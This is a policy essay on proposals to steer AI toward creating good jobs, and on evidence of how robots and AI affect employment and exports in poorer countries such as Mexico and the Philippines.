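The Partnership on AI (PAI) has publicized support for the guidelines, but it has not announced that any company has committed to following them. Its published endorsements come mostly from individuals, many of whom had sat on the committee that oversaw the work. A policy researcher at OpenAI said "we are pleased to work with PAI" on refining the guidelines, and an Intel executive looked forward to helping test them, but neither statement commits the company to a target. On its web page for the guidelines, PAI still asks for help to "drive adoption" and names no adopters.

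The work has had some influence short of adoption. In *Steering AI for shared prosperity*, a brief for the United Nations, Klinova and Bell report that a leading AI company cited the 2021 agenda in its research plans. They are referring to OpenAI's 2022 plan for studying the economic effects of AI that writes code. CECP, a business group, based a diagnostic tool partly on the guidelines, but the tool assesses how well companies listen to employees when they adopt AI, not how many jobs they create or eliminate.

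Since Klinova moved to UN Global Pulse, the UN Secretary-General's innovation lab, the lab has built AI tools for disaster response. According to its annual report for 2025, *Scaling What Matters*, one tool uses anonymized data from about 50 million mobile subscribers in the Philippines to estimate where people have gone after a disaster. Another marks buildings in satellite images that may be damaged, for human analysts to check. In tests on nine disasters, the second tool made initial assessments six times faster and let analysts cover seven times the area.

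The damage tool is a good example of AI that complements workers. Demand for assessments exceeds what the analysts can produce, so the tool lets them do far more without putting one another out of work. But the tool helps only a small group of specialists, and it doesn't show whether a commercial developer would give up a profitable product to protect jobs.

### Can anyone measure the effect on jobs?

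Klinova accepts the objection that it is hard to predict whether a given kind of AI will raise or lower the demand for labor, calling it "well-founded" in her 2023 summary. She replies that governments and companies can still examine the incentives that shape how people use AI, and that these currently favor replacing workers. She and Korinek add that uncertainty does not excuse recklessness, just as a company should not pollute freely merely because scientists can't trace a particular flood to its emissions.

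The reply is convincing for tax policy, which doesn't require forecasting the effect of a single product, but less so for targets. A ton of carbon dioxide has the same warming effect wherever a company emits it, while the same 10 percent gain in output per worker can raise employment by 10 percent or cut it by 9, depending on the market.

Seamans pressed this point at the GovAI event, saying it is much easier to call something measurable than to measure it. Klinova agreed, and said the search for a good metric kept her up at night. She wanted something as simple as the "free range" label on eggs. Carbon targets had taken two decades to gain momentum, and she did not think there would be that much time with AI. The 2023 checklist did not provide such a metric.

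Seamans also asked how likely companies were to regulate themselves. His own evidence was mildly encouraging. About 60 percent of the AI start-ups he and his colleagues surveyed had adopted ethical principles, and those that worked closely with a large technology company were more likely to have done so. He suggested winning over the large companies first. But adopting principles is much easier than committing to a jobs target, which could force a company to give up its best-selling product. Even while endorsing the guidelines, Andrew Kortina, a co-founder of the payment company Venmo, wondered when corporations had last chosen "the right thing over the most profitable thing."

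In their UN brief, Klinova and Bell present voluntary standards as a trial stage. If a few companies show that a standard works, international organizations can more easily persuade governments to adopt it, and governments can then write it into law.

### What if AI can do every job?

Korinek, who chaired the GovAI event, asked how a plan based on good jobs would work in a future where machines do all work more cheaply than people. Klinova replied that most people will depend on wages until then, and that losing jobs too quickly could cause enough unrest to stop technological progress. She wanted AI to advance no faster than the institutions that could share its gains. She noted that even the boldest proposals for a basic income would pay only about $10,000 to $13,000 a year. Bell added that persuading some companies to accept slightly lower profits would be easier than setting up large-scale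 redistribution, especially between countries.

In their paper, Klinova and Korinek do not rule out that people could be better off in a world without work. They write that if AI did make all labor redundant, its developers would have to find ways to share the gains other than through wages. They do not explain how to share those gains across borders. A basic income paid only to US residents would not help a former call-center agent in Manila, so the shorter the transition to a world without work, the less their proposals would help poorer countries.

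### What if a rival builds it anyway?

Suppose a developer decides not to sell the chatbot because it would eliminate jobs. If a competitor sells an equally good one, the agents still lose their jobs, and the only lasting effect of the decision is that the first developer loses the business.

In the 2021 agenda, Klinova and her co-authors come closest to addressing this problem when they discuss countries. They warn that even if a few governments get their policies right, poor-quality automation could still arrive from elsewhere, and they propose international agreement as the solution. They also suggest that restraint might benefit companies, because a credible target could attract buyers and scarce AI researchers may prefer an employer whose values they share. These advantages may be enough to persuade some companies, but they do not stop a less scrupulous competitor from selling to everyone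 else.

Compulsory disclosure would work better because every company under the same regulator would face the same rules and penalties. It would not cover developers in other countries unless their governments agreed to similar rules or the regulator applied its own to everything sold in its market. Neither step would protect an agent in Manila if the competitor's customers were somewhere else.

The problem is much smaller for Klinova's other request, that developers build tools to make workers more valuable. If a company moves its engineers from the chatbot to a tool that helps small farmers raise their harvests, a competitor may still sell the chatbot, but the farmers will have a tool they would otherwise have lacked.

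## Evidence and opposing views on the threat to poorer countries

Klinova had no data in 2021 on how far automation spills over into poorer countries, but economists had begun to measure one kind of spillover, the effect of rich countries' factory robots on trade with poorer countries.

### Do robots in rich countries reduce what they buy from poorer ones?

Losses should be easiest to find in Mexico, because its export factories assemble goods for the United States and robots are good at assembly. In *Robots and Reshoring*, Faber (2020) compared local labor markets across Mexico between 1990 and 2015. He counted an area as highly exposed to US robots if many of its people worked in export industries that American companies were automating and could easily move between countries. American companies might have bought robots because of something that happened in Mexico, so Faber used robot purchases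 in the rest of the world to isolate the part of US robot adoption that had other causes.

In an area with average exposure to US robots, the share of people with jobs grew 0.43 percentage points less than it would have without them. Nationwide, that amounts to about 270,000 fewer jobs over 25 years. Machine operators with little education lost the most. Exports and the number of export factories also fell, as expected if US producers were using robots to make goods they had previously imported.

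In *Does Automation in Rich Countries Hurt Developing Ones?* (2019), Artuc, Christiaensen and Winkler used tax records of exports from each part of Mexico between 2004 and 2014 to estimate that one more robot per thousand US workers cut the growth of exports per worker by 6.7 percent. American companies added about half that many robots in the period, so the actual loss was closer to 3 percent. Unlike Faber, they found no effect on the total number of wage jobs. Factory employment fell in places where machines could easily do the work and rose elsewhere.

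They also studied robots installed in Mexico itself, which is closer to Klinova's concern. These robots reduced wage employment but not total employment, because more people worked for themselves, as day laborers or in family businesses. Klinova predicts this kind of shift from formal to informal work, although these were factory robots, not kiosks.

Studies that cover more countries mostly find that robots increase trade. Artuc, Bastos and Rijkers (2018), in *Robots, Tasks and Trade*, followed trade between rich and poorer countries industry by industry over two decades. When a rich country's industry had 10 percent more robots per worker, its imports from poorer countries were 6.1 percent higher. Robots lower the industry's costs, so it sells more and needs more parts, some of which come from abroad. But the industry's exports to poorer countries were 11.8 percent higher, so manufacturers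 there faced more competition at home. The paper's simulations suggest that wages and living standards in poorer countries may still rise because of lower prices and the extra demand for parts.

Robots have not stopped companies from investing abroad either. According to Brookings' *Have robots grounded the flying geese?*, a 10 percent increase in robots per thousand employees in rich countries was associated with a 5.5 percent increase in the growth of their direct investment in poorer ones. De Nicola, Tan and Tang (2026), in *Are Robots Shifting Foreign Direct Investments?*, also find that robots at home increase investment abroad. The increase comes from more projects and more capital per job, but not more jobs per project, so workers gain less than the sums invested suggest.

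The losses in Mexico and the wider gains are compatible, because robots compete with some foreign workers and create orders for others. In *North-South Trade*, Baur, Flach and colleagues (2023) separated the two effects using export data from individual companies in Mexico, Brazil, Peru and Uruguay. A textile exporter may lose sales when foreign textile mills install robots, but gain sales when foreign carmakers do, since cars contain textiles. They estimate that 10 percent more foreign robots in the exporter's own industry reduced its exports by about 0.4 percent, while the same increase in the industries that bought its products raised them by about 2.4 percent. The loss is statistically weak and becomes insignificant once the sample includes companies that started or stopped exporting, whereas the gain remains significant.

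The invented shirt factory from the discussion of Korinek and Stiglitz shows why a recovery in trade might not bring back the jobs. The poorer country earned $5 a shirt before shipping and tariffs, including $2 for labor. Suppose the clothing company now sews the shirts in its own country but still buys the $3 worth of cloth and other inputs from the poorer country. The company would have to sell two-thirds more shirts for the poorer country to earn as much from exports as before. Cloth mills there would then hire people, but the sewing jobs would not return.

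Much of Mexico's export industry assembles finished goods, so it resembles the sewing factory more than the cloth mill. The United States also seems to differ from other rich countries. Faber points out that when Artuc and colleagues looked at the United States alone, more robots no longer led to more imports from poorer countries.

Dijkstra and Wacker (2025), in *Robots, shoring patterns, and employment*, studied 15 manufacturing industries in 35 countries over the decade to 2018. Industries that added robots faster also grew faster, and their purchases from domestic and foreign suppliers rose about equally. About a quarter of the industries came to rely more on domestic inputs, and among those, the ones with more robots relied more on such inputs. But these industries were growing slowly, so the production they brought home probably created few jobs.

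Robots may do more harm when economic or political uncertainty rises in a supplier country, because they give buyers an alternative to its goods. Faber, Kilic and colleagues (2025), in *Global Value Chains in a World of Uncertainty and Automation*, examined how buyers in rich countries responded to such uncertainty in developing countries. In industries whose work robots could do, a large but not extreme rise in uncertainty (one standard deviation) cut purchases from developing countries by about 10 percent. In other industries, buyers did not shift toward domestic suppliers.

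These studies support the claim that robots hurt countries whose workers do the same tasks, but they give little support to the idea that robots have reduced rich countries' total purchases from poorer ones. The evidence of harm comes mostly from industries like carmaking, which the Brookings article describes as about ten times more robotized than textiles and clothing. Poor countries often start industrializing with clothing, where robots are still rare. A decisive study would track orders and jobs in each garment-exporting country as its customers adopt automated sewing, since combined figures could hide job losses in Bangladesh if Vietnam gained jobs.

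### Is AI closing the route through service exports?

The reassuring results on robots may not apply to services. A factory that uses robots still needs parts that poorer countries can supply, but a bank that replaces its Manila call center with a chatbot has much less left to buy from the Philippines.

Call-center employment has begun to fall worldwide. In October 2026, the workforce data company Revelio Labs reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that it was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. Employment was lower than a year earlier in only the last eight of Revelio's 70 quarterly readings, which go back to 2009, and the latest drop was the steepest.

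The decline started in rich countries. In middle-income countries, call centers used to grow in step with other office work, but after the launch of ChatGPT they stalled or shrank while other office jobs kept increasing, so a general slump in office hiring can't explain the change. Another change specific to call centers could, such as customers doing more for themselves in apps, but call center operators are openly pursuing savings from AI. The chief executive of TaskUs, an outsourcing company, has said that AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25 to 50 percent.

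Revelio also tracked where call-center workers in these middle-income countries went. Of those who moved to other work, 10.8 percent got jobs in technical support, customer success, or software and data, where typical pay was 7 to 13 percent higher. Half moved to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. Here, Klinova seems right to doubt that displaced workers can get the better jobs an economy creates.

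The Philippines is one of the countries with the most to lose from labor-saving AI, but its outsourcing industry reports job growth. In The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), the economist J.C. Punongbayan cites the industry association's figures, according to which contact centers and companies handling other business processes added about 60,000 workers in 2025, for a total of 1.68 million.

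Both sets of figures can be right. An American company with 1,000 agents at home and 1,000 in Manila might introduce a chatbot, cut its American staff to 600 and move some of the remaining work to Manila, raising its staff there to 1,100. Its total employment would fall by 15 percent, while the Philippines would gain 100 jobs. Once few agents were left in America, further cuts would have to come from Manila. The figures also cover different periods, since Revelio's run into 2026.

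Some economists expect AI to send more work abroad. Fortune (2026) describes research on an early AI tool that translated eBay listings and raised international exports by 17.5 percent. Emma Harrington of the University of Virginia thinks something similar may be happening now, as AI makes it easier to hire people who speak another language. If she is right, the new jobs might go to countries where few people speak English, and the Philippines would lose some of its advantage.

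AI can also make existing customer-support agents more productive. Punongbayan cites a 2025 study in which an AI assistant helped them resolve 15 percent more problems an hour, with the largest gains for the least experienced. Philippine companies could use such gains to lower prices and win contracts, though Punongbayan recognizes, as Klinova and Korinek do, that higher productivity does not guarantee more jobs.

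The Philippine industry has lowered its employment target for 2028 from 2.5 million to at most 2.14 million, but the old target would have required growth of 9.6 percent a year, while the new one requires about 4 percent, close to the industry's growth in 2025. Punongbayan thinks the change partly corrects wishful thinking. He also warns that American proposals to discourage offshoring could lead clients to postpone hiring in the Philippines, so even a fall in employment would not prove that AI was responsible.

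He advises moving into harder work, such as financial analysis and health-care administration. AI is improving quickly at complex work too. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. An agent's score is the share of projects on which evaluators judge its work at least as good as the professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 percent.

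The index does not measure job losses, and completing a project is different from handling customer complaints all day. Still, an agent that fails on most projects could take much of freelancers' work, because a client who can recognize a good result might try the agent first and hire a person only when it fails. At a success rate of 41.3 percent, people would lose about two projects in five, unless lower costs led clients to commission more.

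Researchers could estimate AI's effect on call center jobs in the Philippines by comparing payroll records from centers whose clients had introduced chatbots with records from similar centers whose clients had not. National job totals can't show how many jobs the country would have gained without AI. The comparison should track new hires in particular, because companies can stop recruiting long before they dismiss anyone, and a chatbot that handles the simple calls also removes the work on which beginners learn.

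### Will AI replace workers or supply skills that are missing?

Most people in poorer countries work in fields, workshops and markets, and a chatbot can do little of that work. The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), which announces its yearly World Development Report, estimates that generative AI puts 4.5 percent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation, compared with 14.2 percent in high-income ones.

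A smaller percentage of jobs is at risk in poorer countries, but that percentage applies to many more people. Developing countries have about 80 percent of the world's workers, according to the World Bank's *AI's impact on jobs may be smaller in developing countries*. That means roughly 3.6 of every 100 workers worldwide have an at-risk job in a poorer country and 2.8 have one in a rich country, so more than half of the at-risk jobs are in poorer countries.

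In a paper released in March 2026, the International Labour Organization and the World Bank studied 135 countries with about two-thirds of global employment. Digital Watch's *ILO and World Bank paper says GenAI may deepen labour-market divides* reports that in developing countries, the jobs most open to automation are often clerical and administrative ones that have given women and young people a way into decent work. The people who hold these jobs usually have internet access, so an employer could replace them fairly quickly. Many workers whom AI could help lack a reliable connection. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, quotes the paper's phrase for this problem, "small buffer, big bottlenecks."

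All these figures measure exposure, or how much of a job AI could perform or change. They are a poor guide to whether an employer would replace the worker or give her a better tool. Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026), in *Global Automation Atlas*, tried to distinguish these outcomes. They used a large language model to classify 18,797 work tasks in each of 124 economies by whether automation was feasible under local conditions and whether it would replace workers, assist them, or potentially do either.

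The share of tasks that some form of automation could affect ranged from 3.3 percent in South Sudan to 61.6 percent in China. In every country, more of these tasks were suited only to automation that replaces workers than only to automation that assists them, and the imbalance was greatest in poorer countries. Much of this exposure has little to do with AI, since in low-income countries more than half of the exposed tasks called for simple rule-based software and AI was important to only about a third.

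In 11 of 12 countries, the language model's classifications predicted companies' level of technology more accurately than scores that ignored local conditions, though the classifications are not observations of what employers do. The percentages are not forecasts of job losses, because they count tasks on a standard American list regardless of how many people in a country perform them.

In *The intelligence is plenty but the workers are few*, the economist Daniel Björkegren questions whether poorer countries should prefer AI that assists workers. Managers, technicians and professionals make up 41 percent of workers in rich countries but less than 10 percent in low- and middle-income ones. A tool that makes accountants more productive does little for a town without accountants. Software that does the whole job could write a marketing plan for a shopkeeper with little schooling. Kenya has two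 doctors for every 10,000 people, compared with 37 in the United States, so automated medical advice in Kenya would often reach patients who had no doctor to consult.

His case challenges the usual contrast between automation and augmentation, but it fits Klinova's economy-wide definition of labor-saving technology better than it may seem. Software that does the work of an accountant the shop could not have hired doesn't eliminate a job, and it may let the shop grow and hire staff.

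Björkegren also cautions that AI can't do much for a clinic or market that keeps no digital records, and that even automated systems will probably need experts to oversee them. Millions of automated data scientists might do little for small farmers, whose main problems have little to do with data science. Bad medical advice from a machine could also go uncorrected where patients have few ways to seek redress for malpractice.

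The World Bank is more confident. Its *World Development Report 2026* (2026) promotes "small AI," cheap tools that work through text messages, voice calls and basic phones. According to the report, AI is already speeding up medical screening, giving farmers better weather forecasts and helping teachers prepare lessons. These tools supply scarce skills, but they don't by themselves create jobs for the clerks whom other software replaces.

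Trials could show which effect is larger. Researchers could give automated accounting or marketing help to small businesses in some towns and not in others, then compare town-wide employment and wages. Looking only at the businesses that received help would miss rivals that lost customers and bookkeepers who lost clients.

### Why low exposure at home does not protect exports

A Bangladeshi garment worker with almost no exposure to AI in her own factory could still lose her job in the way Korinek and Stiglitz describe, if the factory's customer moves its order to a factory in Ohio that uses robots.

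The *Global Automation Atlas* shows how large the gap could be between exposure to automation at home and exposure through trade. For workers in low-income countries, Garg and colleagues classify 43.2 percent of tasks as open to automation under American conditions but not under local ones. They reasonably exclude these tasks when they estimate what local employers might automate. But if the product can be traded, a machine in America could compete with workers whom no local machine would replace. Many of these tasks, such as serving food, produce nothing that a country could export, so the share of work at risk through trade is far below 43.2 percent.

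Lost exports also affect people whose own work is safe from AI. In a hypothetical country with 10 million workers, 300,000 answer calls for foreign companies and earn $6,000 a year each. If chatbots replace half of them, employment falls by 1.5 percent at first. The country also loses $900 million a year in wages from abroad, which had paid for imported fuel and medicine and for local haircuts, meals and bus rides. Barbers and other local businesses then lose customers.

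Exposure estimates could account for this if researchers scored each export job by the machines, wages and interest rates in the customer's country. They would then use American conditions to score a sewing job in Dhaka that supplied a store in Chicago, but still use Bangladeshi conditions for one that supplied a local market.
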